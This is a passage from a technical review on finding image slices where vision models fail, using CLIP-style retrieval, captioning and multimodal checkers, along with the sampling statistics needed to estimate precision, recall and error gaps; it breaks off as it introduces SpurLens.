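Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and higher if they occur together more often. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy in naming the object was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Using a much larger encoder reduced the difference only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Accuracy also fell, by up to 10 points, when they pasted a small picture of something rarely paired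 with the object into real photographs.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested retrieval on object combinations that were absent from the training data, and found that they could predict CLIP's performance from how common each object was on its own. The two results are compatible if CLIP can recognise new combinations but does somewhat better on familiar ones, because even a small difference in score can put the familiar ones first in a ranking.

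Selecting images by their content tends to make a dataset less diverse, even when people do the selecting. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) built an alternative to ImageNet by matching captions without looking at the images. In almost 70% of the classes, the new images were more diverse than ImageNet's.

### SPELUNKA: finding what the ranking favours

Size and position are easy to anticipate, but a ranking may also favour features that nobody thought to check. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, introduced an automated way to find them. It starts with a set of images that all belong to one category, such as faces, and a query to investigate:

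1. A captioning model, BLIP in the main experiments, describes every image.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1, extracts objects and descriptions of up to two words from each caption, such as "smiling" or "brick wall". The researchers call these entities.
3. A clustering algorithm merges entities with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television". Entities that appear fewer than ten times drop out.
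4. The retrieval model ranks the images for the query. For each entity, the method subtracts its frequency in the whole set from its frequency in the top $k$.
5. The method repeats the calculation on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the dataset with replacement. It reports the entity if the middle 95% of the results are all above zero or all below it, usually with a minimum shift of 5 percentage points.

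On FairFace, a collection of faces, the retrieval model AIMv2 ranked smiling people higher for the query "good". The query "person" should fit every face equally well, but 20 entities shifted by more than 5 points in at least one of the five models tested. For AIMv2, "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common in the top $k$ than in the whole set, "Asian man" 16.9 points and "smiling" 12.3 points. Results differed between models, and a large CLIP model trained on the public LAION data ranked smiling faces lower, by 8.7 points.

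With so many entities, some will pass the bootstrap test by chance, so a second dataset is a useful check. Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" query on UTKFace, another face dataset. Fifteen of the significant associations involved entities found in both datasets, and 14 of them had the same direction in both. The exception was the large CLIP model's bias against smiling. If each direction had an even chance of matching, at least 14 of 15 would match only about once in 2,000 attempts. The associations are not independent, since seven concern AIMv2, but the result is good evidence that most of the preferences come from the models and not just from one dataset.

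In another test, a random half of a set of television photographs was turned grey, and the whole set was searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 photographs was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the entity with the largest shift.

For each of six queries, they also took the 16 entities with the largest shifts and measured every image's similarity to the entities' names. They then trained a classifier to predict from these 16 similarities whether an image was in the top 5% for the query. They report an average AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.93. A version of Domino adapted to the task scored between 0.72 and 0.86.

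The AUROC shows that the entities help predict the ranking, but not that they cause it. The 16 similarities and the query's score all come from the same image embedding. Since some images score high for almost any text, even 16 random words might predict the top 5% fairly well. The grey televisions are more convincing evidence because the researchers controlled the feature themselves.

### How captioning errors affect the result

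Captioning models miss some things and invent others. Parent and colleagues give a short proof that this need not reverse the result. Let $\alpha$ be the captioner's true positive rate for an entity, meaning the share of images with the entity whose captions mention it. Let $\beta$ be the false positive rate, the share of images without the entity whose captions mention it anyway. If the true frequency is $p$, the expected measured frequency is

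$$\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)p$$

Subtracting the value for the whole set from the value for the top $k$ removes the first $\beta$:

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

For example, suppose 30% of all the faces and 50% of the top $k$ are smiling. If smiles appear in the captions for 60% of the smiling faces ($\alpha$) and 5% of the others ($\beta$), the measured frequencies are 21.5% and 32.5%. The measured shift is 11 points instead of 20, but it has the right sign, as it does whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.

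This applies to expected values, so the paper adds a bound for random variation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured shift lies within

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\right)\log\tfrac4\delta}$$

of its expected value, where $n$ is the size of the whole set. For 2,000 images, a top $k$ of 100 and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is about 15 points. Only two of the 15 associations tested on UTKFace had a larger shift in FairFace. The bound is deliberately cautious, so smaller shifts can still be real, but the evidence for them has to come from the bootstrap and the second dataset.

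The proof also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in the top $k$ as in the whole set. If they differ, and the entity is equally common in both, the measured shift is

$$(\alpha_k-\alpha)\,p+(\beta_k-\beta)(1-p)$$

with $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ as the rates in the top $k$. Suppose 30% of the images show a hat, both overall and in the top $k$, and the captioner never invents one. If it mentions 60% of hats overall but 90% in the top $k$, where they are larger, the method reports a shift of 9 points that doesn't exist. If only 25% of the top $k$ showed a hat, the true shift would be −5 points but the measured one +4.5.

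Two papers give good reasons to expect such differences. In *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025), generated descriptions of everyday photographs named 69% of the labelled object classes, so the rate could vary considerably. The omitted objects are probably the less conspicuous ones. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026), detectors that locate objects named in a text query gave large objects higher scores than small ones, and a fixed threshold of 0.3 systematically removed the small ones.

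False positives may also vary. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA, a multimodal language model, tended to answer "yes" when asked about objects that often occur together, whatever the image showed. If it makes the same mistake in captions, its captions of typical scenes, which are common in the top $k$, will more often include expected objects that aren't there. LLaVA, one of the alternative captioners for SPELUNKA, gave results similar to BLIP's, but different captioners can share a bias.

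The assumption is more plausible for FairFace, where every image is a close view of a face, than for street scenes. An investigator can test it by labelling a random sample from the top $k$ and another from the whole set, then estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each.

When a concept is unlabelled, there is no complete set of images showing it to compare with the top $k$. Comparing the top $k$ for "snow" with the whole dataset would mainly show that snow tends to appear with skis and winter coats. It is more useful to compare the top $k$ with snowy images from further down the ranking, once someone has confirmed that those images show snow.

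### Gender, region and income

A gender-neutral query can still return more images of men than of women. In earlier work reviewed in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), about 64% of the images that CLIP retrieved for such queries showed men. That figure includes the effect of any gender imbalance in the dataset itself.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) isolates the effect of the ranking by dividing each group's share of the top 100 images, $\hat p_a$, by its share of the dataset, $p_a$. A query's skew is the largest value of $|\log(\hat p_a/p_a)|$ across the groups. If women make up 50% of a dataset and 36% of the top 100, the skew is 0.33. *From Global to Local* (2025) replaces the dataset share with an ideal share. For measuring errors, the group's share of the slice is the right comparison, because the aim is to represent the slice as it is.

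Such a skew could hide a failure. The classifier that Gannamaneni and colleagues tested on celebrity photographs did worst on women in hats, so the problem would look smaller if a search for hats returned mostly men.

The evidence on ethnicity varies with the model and the groups compared. AIMv2 strongly favoured Asian faces for "person", and a small CLIP model favoured them by 6 to 7 points. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found no significant difference between CLIP's "person" scores for Latino and white faces, but with only 50 images per group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

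The ranking can also favour some regions within a single country. *IndicFairFace* (Mohsin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collected equal numbers of faces from India's 28 states and 8 union territories. A few states, including Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Gujarat, dominated the top 500 images for "Indian person". Because the dataset was balanced, the imbalance must come from the ranking. The training data may be partly responsible, since *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that captioned training datasets cover some regions much better than others.

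The largest measured effects concern income. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) used CLIP to search the household photographs in Dollar Street for each of the dataset's topics. For a topic with $N$ photographs, it retrieved the $N$ with the highest scores. The search missed 86.5% of the relevant photographs in the quarter of images from the poorest households. For "toilet paper", recall was 7.3% in the poorest quarter and 86.5% in the richest.

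Part of the difference arises because the same label covers different things. Some households use leaves, grass or newspaper as toilet paper, and a search for "toilet paper" may reasonably rank images of these lower, but an investigator may need the images that the search misses. "Wardrobe", one of the classes in which B2T had found failures in poorer homes, was also among the topics for which CLIP's recall varied most with income. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy in naming Dollar Street objects fell by 25.7% from high to low incomes. The retrieval model may well therefore fail on the same kinds of images as the model under test.

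### Images that contain the query as text

CLIP recognises text in images, so a printed word can raise an image's score as much as the thing it names. CLIP learned this from web captions that repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text detector on LAION-2B, a public training set of about two billion images. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and about 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one of the words.

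They then painted over the repeated words and used the original CLIP to measure the similarity between image and caption again. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.334, so the missing words caused most of the fall. A difference of this size can easily change an image's place in a ranking. *Beyond Cropped Regions* (2025) deliberately uses CLIP's ability to read text in images, building on the model to retrieve photographs by the Chinese words written in them.

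A query for snow may retrieve a poster that contains the word "snow" but shows no snow, which lowers precision. Checking the images removes these false matches, but the remaining images may still be unrepresentative. A ski advertisement with both snow and the word "snow" may rank above an ordinary snowy street, and the model under test may perform differently on advertisements. A text detector can flag retrieved images that contain words from the query, so that the investigator can compare error rates with and without them.

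### Sampling across score bands

The most direct remedy is to check images from the whole ranking instead of only the top. The investigator divides the ranking into bands, draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the band. Here is the full ranking for the snow query, with the same easy and hard photographs as before:

| Rank | Photographs | With snow | Signs missed in snow | Error rate in snow |
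|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 21–80 | 60 | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 81–280 | 200 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| 281–1,000 | 720 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Let $N_b$ be the number of images in band $b$ and $n_b$ the number checked. Of those checked, $c_b$ show the concept, and the model is wrong on $m_b$ of these. The estimated error rate on the slice is

$$\hat E=\frac{\sum_b N_b\,m_b/n_b}{\sum_b N_b\,c_b/n_b}$$

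Suppose the investigator checks 20, 30, 40 and 72 photographs from the four bands and finds 20, 20, 6 and 1 with snow, of which the model missed 2, 11, 5 and 1. Scaling these counts up to the full size of each band gives an estimated error rate of (2 + 22 + 25 + 10) / (20 + 40 + 30 + 10), or 59%, close to the true 55%. Checking the 162 top-ranked photographs instead would take the same effort and find about 72 with snow rather than 47, but the estimated error rate would be about 46%.

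This estimate is noisier because the single snowy photograph from the last band stands for ten. If the sample had contained three, all missed, the estimate would have been 66%. For a very rare concept, an investigator might check hundreds of images in the lowest band without finding any examples. It is then better to leave that band out and say that the result applies only to images above a certain rank.

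Varied queries take less work but are less reliable. They need to differ in content. Mohsin and colleagues found that near-synonyms such as "Indian citizen" and "resident of India" gave similar results. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) added descriptions of income to queries for Dollar Street. A suffix indicating poverty gave the best recall for lower-income images in 26 of 42 countries, but lowered recall for richer homes. For snow, an investigator could add queries for a distant sign, a half-covered sign and a snowstorm at night. These would help find hard images, but the combined set is still not a random sample, and there is no obvious way to weight it.

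Projection debiasing changes the query itself. If $t$ is the query's embedding and $u$ is the embedding of an unwanted attribute, such as "smiling", the new query is

$$t'=t-(t\cdot u)\,u$$

which is at right angles to $u$. When Parent and colleagues did this for "good", the share of smiling faces in the top $k$ moved back in line with the whole set. The same correction made grey and colour televisions about equally common in the results for "expensive".

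Mohsin and colleagues used a stronger version that changes the image embeddings. They repeatedly trained classifiers to tell the Indian states apart and removed the directions the classifiers used. This reduced the variance between states in average similarity by about 37% and lowered accuracy on other benchmarks by less than 1.5%. But this version needs labels for the attribute, and both versions correct only biases that someone has already identified. Both also risk removing part of the concept if it overlaps with the unwanted attribute.

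Varied queries are therefore most useful for finding hard examples, and projection is most useful for removing a known distraction. Sampling across bands is the safest of the three for estimating the error rate on a slice, because it works even if nobody knows what the ranking favours.

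## Checking the retrieved images with people, detectors and captioning models

If the retrieved set is small, a person can look at every image. Checking the 80 photographs retrieved for the snow query would take a few minutes. For a set of thousands, a person can estimate the precision from a random sample.

Suppose a person checks $m$ randomly chosen images and finds that $c$ of them show the concept. The estimated precision is $\hat p=c/m$, and its standard error is

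$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{m}}$$

If 42 of 60 images show the concept, the estimated precision is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.06, so the true precision probably lies between 0.58 and 0.82. Halving the standard error would take 240 images. If all 60 images show the concept, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. The "rule of three" is a better guide in that case. If none of $m$ sampled images is wrong, the share of wrong images in the whole set is below about $3/m$ with 95% confidence. For 60 images, that limit is 5%.

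The sample has to come from the whole retrieved set, because precision is usually higher among the top 60 images than among the rest. The person checking also needs a written definition of the concept, because even "snowy" is ambiguous. The annotators of BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, used the label when snow lay on the ground, whereas *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2025) reserved it for falling snow.

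### Why recall is harder to estimate

Estimating recall requires estimating how many images of the concept the query missed, and these are scattered among all the images it did not retrieve. Suppose a query retrieves 500 images from a dataset of 100,000, and 350 of them show the concept. If 0.5% of the other 99,500 images also show it, the query missed about 498, and its recall is 350 / 848, or 41%.

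A random sample of 60 unretrieved images cannot give an estimate close to the true recall, because it contains only 0.3 examples on average. There is a 74% chance that it contains none, in which case the investigator would estimate the recall as 100%. If it contains one, the investigator would estimate that the query missed 1,658 images and that the recall is 17%.

Stratified sampling by score makes better use of the same effort. It applies the earlier method of score bands to the unretrieved images. Most of the missed images are likely to be just below the cut-off:

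| Rank | Images | Showing the concept | Checked | Examples expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501–2,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 30 |
| 2,501–10,000 | 7,500 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| 10,001–100,000 | 90,000 | 48 | 200 | 0.1 |

A typical result would be 30, 4 and 0 examples. Scaling these counts up to the size of each band gives an estimated 450 missed images and a recall of 44%, close to the true 41%. A simple random sample of 600 unretrieved images would contain three examples on average, and the standard error of the estimated number missed would be 287 instead of 172.

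Finding no examples in 200 images from the last band only shows that their share is probably below 1.5%, or 1,350 of the band's 90,000 images. If the query had missed that many, recall would be 16%. Unless the investigator can check thousands of images from this band, it is more honest to report recall only among the top 10,000.

### Choosing which images to label

Database researchers have studied the same problem. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) wanted to find hummingbirds in about nine months of video, where fewer than 0.1% of the frames contain one. Their method gives every frame a quick-to-compute score, and a person or a larger model checks a limited number of frames. The user sets a target, such as 90% recall, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 5%. The method then uses a sample of checked frames to choose a score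 threshold that leaves a margin for sampling error.

Earlier systems left no such margin, and with a target of 90% precision, their approach gave less than 65% precision in over half of 100 runs. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) repeats the warning that uniform sampling without corrections can return too few of the matching records.

Importance sampling, an alternative to fixed bands, gives higher-scoring images a greater chance of selection, then weights each labelled image in inverse proportion to that chance. Kang, Gan and colleagues found that making the chance proportional to the score is usually no better than uniform sampling. Using the square root of the score works better if the scores are reliable. They also add some uniformly chosen images in case the scores are misleading.

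Raw CLIP similarities would not work well because they vary too little. If images with the concept score 0.30 and the others score 0.20, the square root makes each image in the first group only 22% more likely to be selected. An investigator would first have to turn the similarities into rough probabilities, or use bands instead.

According to *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), researchers generally consider importance sampling better than stratified sampling at reducing variance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined the two in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* to estimate classifiers' error rates. The same estimator works for any yes-or-no property, including whether an image shows a concept.

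With 100 labels on the MNIST handwritten digits, the combined method's mean squared error was about one-ninth that of uniform sampling. With 500 labels on credit records, it reduced the error by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.1 for stratified sampling alone and almost no reduction for importance sampling alone. But on a second set of digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combined method (a factor of 3.4 against 2.2). The gain depends on how well the scores predict the answer, so in a text search it will vary by concept.

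### What changes when a model does the checking

A second model can check far more images than a person can, but the share it accepts can differ from the precision, which is the share that show the concept. Suppose the model accepts 90% of the images that show the concept and 20% of those that don't. If 350 of the 500 retrieved images show the concept, it accepts 315 of them and 30 of the other 150. It therefore accepts 69% of the set, close to the precision of 70%, but only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If only 100 of the 500 images showed the concept, the model would accept 34% of the set, although the precision would be 20%.

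The same model is useful as a filter on the retrieved images. Of the 345 images it accepts, 315 contain the concept, a precision of 91%, and recall falls only from 41% to 37%. The model would be much less useful on the 99,500 unretrieved images, where it would find 448 of the missing examples but also accept about 19,800 wrong images. The filter works after the search because the concept is common among the retrieved images.

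This calculation assumes that the second model is no more likely to accept wrong images retrieved by the search than other wrong images. It may be more likely to, especially if the two models are related. LLaVA, for example, has an image encoder from the CLIP family. If the second model accepted 60% of the wrong images in the retrieved set instead of 20%, the precision after filtering would be 78%.

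The second model's mistakes can also correlate with the errors being studied. Rivera and colleagues found that multimodal models often mistook cars' red rear lights for traffic lights in the dark. A set of "scenes with a traffic light" selected by such a model would contain too many night scenes. If the model under test does badly at night, traffic lights would appear to cause its errors.

People therefore still need to label a sample. It should include images that the second model rejected, because labelling only the accepted images can't reveal how many correct ones were wrongly rejected.

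### Three kinds of checking model

| Model | Input | Output | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-vocabulary detector | An image and the names of objects | Boxes with confidence scores | Missing small objects, misreading relations |
| Visual question answering model | An image and a question | A short answer | Inconsistent wording, answers that don't fit the question |
| Multimodal language model | An image and instructions, sometimes with a marked region | Text, or a probability of "yes" | Inventing details, guessing at what a still image can't show |

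An open-vocabulary detector is a good choice for objects such as hats because it also shows where the objects are and how many there are. It usually takes well under a second per image on a GPU. But a fixed confidence threshold can discard detections of small objects, and small hats may be the ones an investigator most needs to find.

In a related approach, Xu, Dhanani and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration of VCR*, divide each image into segments, cluster the segments' CLIP-type embeddings and give each cluster the closest label from a list. They then look for combinations of nearby segments and box properties that are associated with poor detection, such as three segments of people, no car and several overlapping boxes. They acknowledge that the labels can be noisy or wrong, and let users correct them by hand.

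Multimodal language models are the most flexible and vary most in speed. When Rivera and colleagues limited the output to ten tokens (words or parts of words), LLaVA-1.5 took 0.4 seconds per image and a high-resolution model, Composer-HD, took 15 seconds. The time can be much shorter if the model only has to answer "yes" or "no". In *GH-ESD*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, needed 10 seconds for 1,000 images on one A100 processor.

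### HiBug and HiBug2: tag every image, then search

Instead of checking the results of one query, a second model can label the whole dataset in advance. Chen, Li and Xu, in *HiBug* (2023), did this in four steps:

1. The user describes the task to ChatGPT, which lists relevant attributes, such as hair colour or age.
2. BLIP, an image-text model that can answer questions, suggests values for each attribute from a few representative images.
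3. BLIP assigns one of these values to every image.
4. The program groups images with the same values and reports the groups with low accuracy.

On dcbench, the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues built for Domino, HiBug gave the name of the feature behind a false correlation, or a synonym, in 73% of the problems, while Domino described the slice correctly in 41%. These figures are not directly comparable because HiBug's covers only the 457 of 880 problems where the correlation was above 0.7. For rare subclasses, HiBug gave the right name or a synonym in 67% of 99 problems, compared with 39% for Domino.

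Many of the weak groups remained weak on new images, but some of the gap disappeared. These groups had been at least 20 points below the model's overall accuracy on the validation data. On new images, their accuracy was 24 points below the average for all groups in a task with retail products, but only about 10 points below it in the other two tasks, lipstick and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Part of the original gap was probably due to chance, as expected when groups are picked for their low accuracy.

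HiBug's tags were often inconsistent. For age, they included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different groups. For skin tone, they mixed colours with "Asian". Its successor, *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), also called DebugAgent, sets the list of values before tagging begins. A GPT model compares pairs of images to suggest attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. It then chooses one value per attribute for every image, with "not visible" as an option where needed. One query takes about six seconds but covers all the attributes, and a dataset of 10,000 images takes about 30 minutes with 50 queries in parallel.

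The program then searches the combinations of tags. Adding a tag to a combination can only reduce the number of matching images, so once a combination has fewer than ten images, the program can skip every larger combination that contains it. For combinations of four attributes, this made the search 510 times faster than trying them all.

On photographs of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 combinations of three tags on which a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below its average. These are not all separate problems, since retraining the classifier on 20 photographs of white, sitting teddy bears also raised its accuracy on groups of images that shared only one of those tags. Some may also be due to chance. If a model is right 78% of the time on every kind of image, its accuracy will be at least 20 points lower on about 5% of random groups of ten images.

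Chen, Zhao and Xu argue that tagging errors matter little because a few misplaced images do not change a slice's average. This is reasonable for common tags but not for rare ones. If a tag applies to 20 of the 4,250 photographs in the bear dataset and the tagging model wrongly assigns it to 1% of the rest, the slice will contain about 42 wrong images, about twice the number of correct ones.

### GH-ESD: check hypotheses on individual objects

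Tags describe properties separately, so they are poorly suited to describing a failure such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person". *GH-ESD*, by researchers at Apple, uses whole sentences instead. It also examines individual objects, because a detector can miss one bicycle in a photograph but find the others.

A language model first writes hypotheses about what might make the task hard. It writes more from captions of regions in a sample of the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then receives each hypothesis with an image and the coordinates of one object, and has to answer "yes" or "no". If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers, the matching score is

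$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

On part of the benchmark, mean average precision was 0.47 with the formula and 0.23 when the model wrote a number instead. Adding "not sure" as a third answer lowered mean average precision to 0.18.

The last step tests whether errors become more common as the matching score rises. For objects scoring above 0.5, the program fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window of scores, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes false alarms likely if the windows are narrow. For five objects with evenly spaced scores from 0.90 to 0.95, the slope would be 16 if only the highest-scoring one was an error. A second version of the test requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, which seems safer. The two versions performed about equally well,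 with F1 scores of 0.77 for the first and 0.78 for the second.

To evaluate the method, the researchers built a benchmark from more than 12,000 photographs. Three experts defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. These are the results for the 21 kinds that concern object detection:

| | HiBug | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
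| Precision@20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

HiBug2 scored 0.63 on Precision@10 with either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a weaker language model does not explain the difference. GH-ESD also gave the user less to read, returning 102 hypotheses compared with HiBug2's 3,666 combinations. A language model matched 74% of GH-ESD's hypotheses to a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's combinations.

Checking individual objects helped in one example. For faces partly hidden by objects, Precision@10 was 0.80 when the model examined each face and 0.60 when it examined whole images. However, the researchers replaced all predictions outside the defined failures with the correct answers. In a real dataset, unrelated errors would make weak slices harder to find.

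### Contrastive and generative models compared

*Towards Scenario Retrieval of Real Driving Data with Large Vision-Language Models* reports the largest measured advantage for generative models on driving scenes. Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues (2024) ran 189 queries on BDD100K with three models and judged the top results by hand. CLIP and BLIP-2 compared embeddings. BakLLaVA, a version of LLaVA, captioned each image in advance, and the search ran on the captions. The table gives the average of the precision in the top 1, 5 and 10 results.

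| Detail in the query | CLIP | BLIP-2 | BakLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as "rain" or "pedestrian" | 86% | 91% | 99% |
| Medium, such as "strong rain" | 59% | 75% | 92% |
| High, such as a sign's speed limit | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| All queries | 63% | 79% | 93% |

For signs with a given speed limit, none of CLIP's top results were correct, while nearly all of the other two models' were. But the test suited BakLLaVA, because its captioning prompt listed the same categories of detail that the queries covered. A caption written in advance can't help a search for a detail that the prompt left out. The study measured precision only among the top-ranked results, so it doesn't show which model missed fewer matching scenes. In a separate set of questions, BakLLaVA invented the directions in which cars were moving.

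Rivera and colleagues compared multimodal models with each other and with ordinary classifiers, but not with CLIP. On 257 German driving scenes, the best model for each category was right about the presence of people in 91% of the scenes and about traffic lights in 93%. The best accuracy for the number of lanes was 49%. The models also tended to report a crosswalk wherever pedestrians were crossing, and often misjudged from a single frame whether the car was moving.

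On BDD100K, a small ResNet trained on the dataset's labels classified the surroundings correctly in 81% of scenes, compared with 65% for the best multimodal model. For weather, the figures were 77% and 75%. However, the multimodal models had higher F1 scores, which here give rare classes the same weight as common ones. A small classifier may still be a good alternative if an investigator needs the same few concepts repeatedly and can label some training images.

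A more recent comparison in *GH-ESD* uses everyday photographs from the NICO++ dataset and changes only the model that matches images to hypotheses. Precision@10 was 0.51 with SigLIP, 0.69 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.71 with GPT-4o. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed. An encoder such as SigLIP should still need less computation for each new hypothesis, because it can reuse stored image embeddings, while a generative model has to process the images again.

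### When a second model is worth adding

At the speeds measured in that comparison, one concept would take:

| Model | 10,000 images | 1 million images |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, with embeddings already stored | 1 second | Under 2 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one processor | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| GPT-4o with 10 parallel requests | 50 minutes | 3.5 days |

For a test set of 10,000 images and a few concepts, an investigator can skip the embedding search and run the generative model on every image. This avoids losing images that the encoder ranks too low. For a million images and a hundred concepts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would take more than 11 days, so embedding search is the better first pass. It is also better for trying many wordings and seeing the results immediately. The generative model can then check the top few thousand images for the concepts that look promising.

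For some concepts, a second model mainly adds its own errors. CLIP's precision for men in portraits was already 0.99, so a filter that wrongly rejects 10% of the correct images would lower recall far more than it could raise precision. A second model also can't resolve what counts as pale skin, because people disagree about it, or detect from a single frame whether a car is turning. It is most useful when the encoder performs poorly on something clearly visible, such as the number on a speed sign or the colour of a pedestrian's trousers.

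## Testing whether a concept is linked to errors

Once an investigator has images that really show a concept, they can compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate on a reference set. Both sets should come from the same class, because some classes are harder than others. For example, the object detector that Johnson and colleagues tested missed 26% of the skis and 17% of the giraffes. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of each, and people appear in 900 of the ski photographs and 100 of the giraffe photographs but do not affect how often the detector misses either object. Overall, the detector still misses 25% of the objects when people are present and 18% when they are not. This 7-point gap comes entirely from the difference between skis and giraffes, and it disappears when the investigator tests each class separately.

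### The error gap and its uncertainty

Suppose an investigator has 40 photographs of stop signs in snow and 100 without snow. The model misses the sign in 12 of the first group (30%) and 10 of the second (10%), so the error gap is 20 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{40}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{100}}\approx0.078$$

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 5 to 35 points. This is good evidence of a link between snow and errors, but the link could be weak or very strong.

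Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of snowy photographs, 40. Even with unlimited snow-free photographs, the interval would narrow only to 6–34 points. Four times as many photographs in both groups would narrow it to about 12–28 points.

The formula is unreliable when one of the sets contains very few errors, because a set with no errors adds nothing to the standard error. Newcombe's method avoids this problem by combining a separate interval for each error rate. In the example it gives 6 to 36 points, so the choice of method matters little here. Both intervals cover only chance variation between random samples, not wrong labels or a ranking that favours easy images.

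### Which images to compare with

Whether a concept appears linked to errors can depend on the reference set. In the tests by Johnson and colleagues, the detector recognised the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 photographs and 58% of the whole class. If it recognised the broccoli in 60% of the photographs that match a hypothesis, that rate would be 28 points lower than in the top 100 but 2 points higher than in the whole class.

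The reference set should be selected in the same way as the images of the concept. If those images are a random sample from several score bands rather than the top of a ranking, the reference set should be a random sample too.

A test can also account for how well any model could do on the same images. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, subtract a baseline risk, the loss that even an ideal classifier would have on the slice. A stop sign completely buried in snow would raise any model's error rate, so it would not count as a weakness of the model being tested. In practice they cannot measure the baseline, so they use only slices where the class should be obvious. For real photographs, an investigator could approximate it by asking people to label the images without seeing the existing labels.

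### Comparing the two ends of a ranking

Another approach is to rank the images of one class by how strongly they seem to show the concept, then compare the model's accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. This way, the investigator doesn't have to decide which images show the concept.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, did this for spurious cues, meaning things that often accompany a class but are not part of it, such as the water around an otter. They took the five internal features of one network that contributed most to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. People then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and judged what it responded to. Of the 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature, 630 involved a spurious cue, and these covered 357 classes. The spuriosity of an image $x$ is the average of its standardised activations:

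$$\text{spuriosity}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. The "spurious gap" is the accuracy on the 10 highest-ranked validation images minus the accuracy on the 10 lowest-ranked. Across 89 models, average accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the images without the cues.

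In 15.7% of the classes, the gap had the opposite sign, meaning that accuracy was lower when the cue was prominent. The most striking example is the car wheel class, where accuracy was 54.2% lower when the body of the car was prominent. In such images a model may well predict a type of car, which is a different ImageNet class. The study also found that 63.8% of the spurious features were essential features of some other class. A large gap therefore doesn't always mean that the model failed to recognise what is in the image, since the label may name only one of the objects in it.

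Wang and colleagues also found that models tend to have their largest gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. They conclude that the bias depends much more on the training data than on how a model was trained. This is plausible, but the correlation is probably too high because they tested all 89 models on the same 20 images per class. A few hard images at one end of a ranking would change the gap in the same direction for every model.

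The images can be ranked with a text query instead of internal features, but it is safer to leave the class name out of the query. Photographs in which the otter is tiny or hidden will tend to score low for "a photo of an otter in water", and a classifier is likely to fail on them whether or not they show water. Errors could then seem linked to a lack of water even if they are not. Ranking the otter photographs by "water" alone should reduce this problem.

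### SpurLens: ranking images with an object detector

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, used the same comparison to test multimodal language models. Their method finds the cues automatically:

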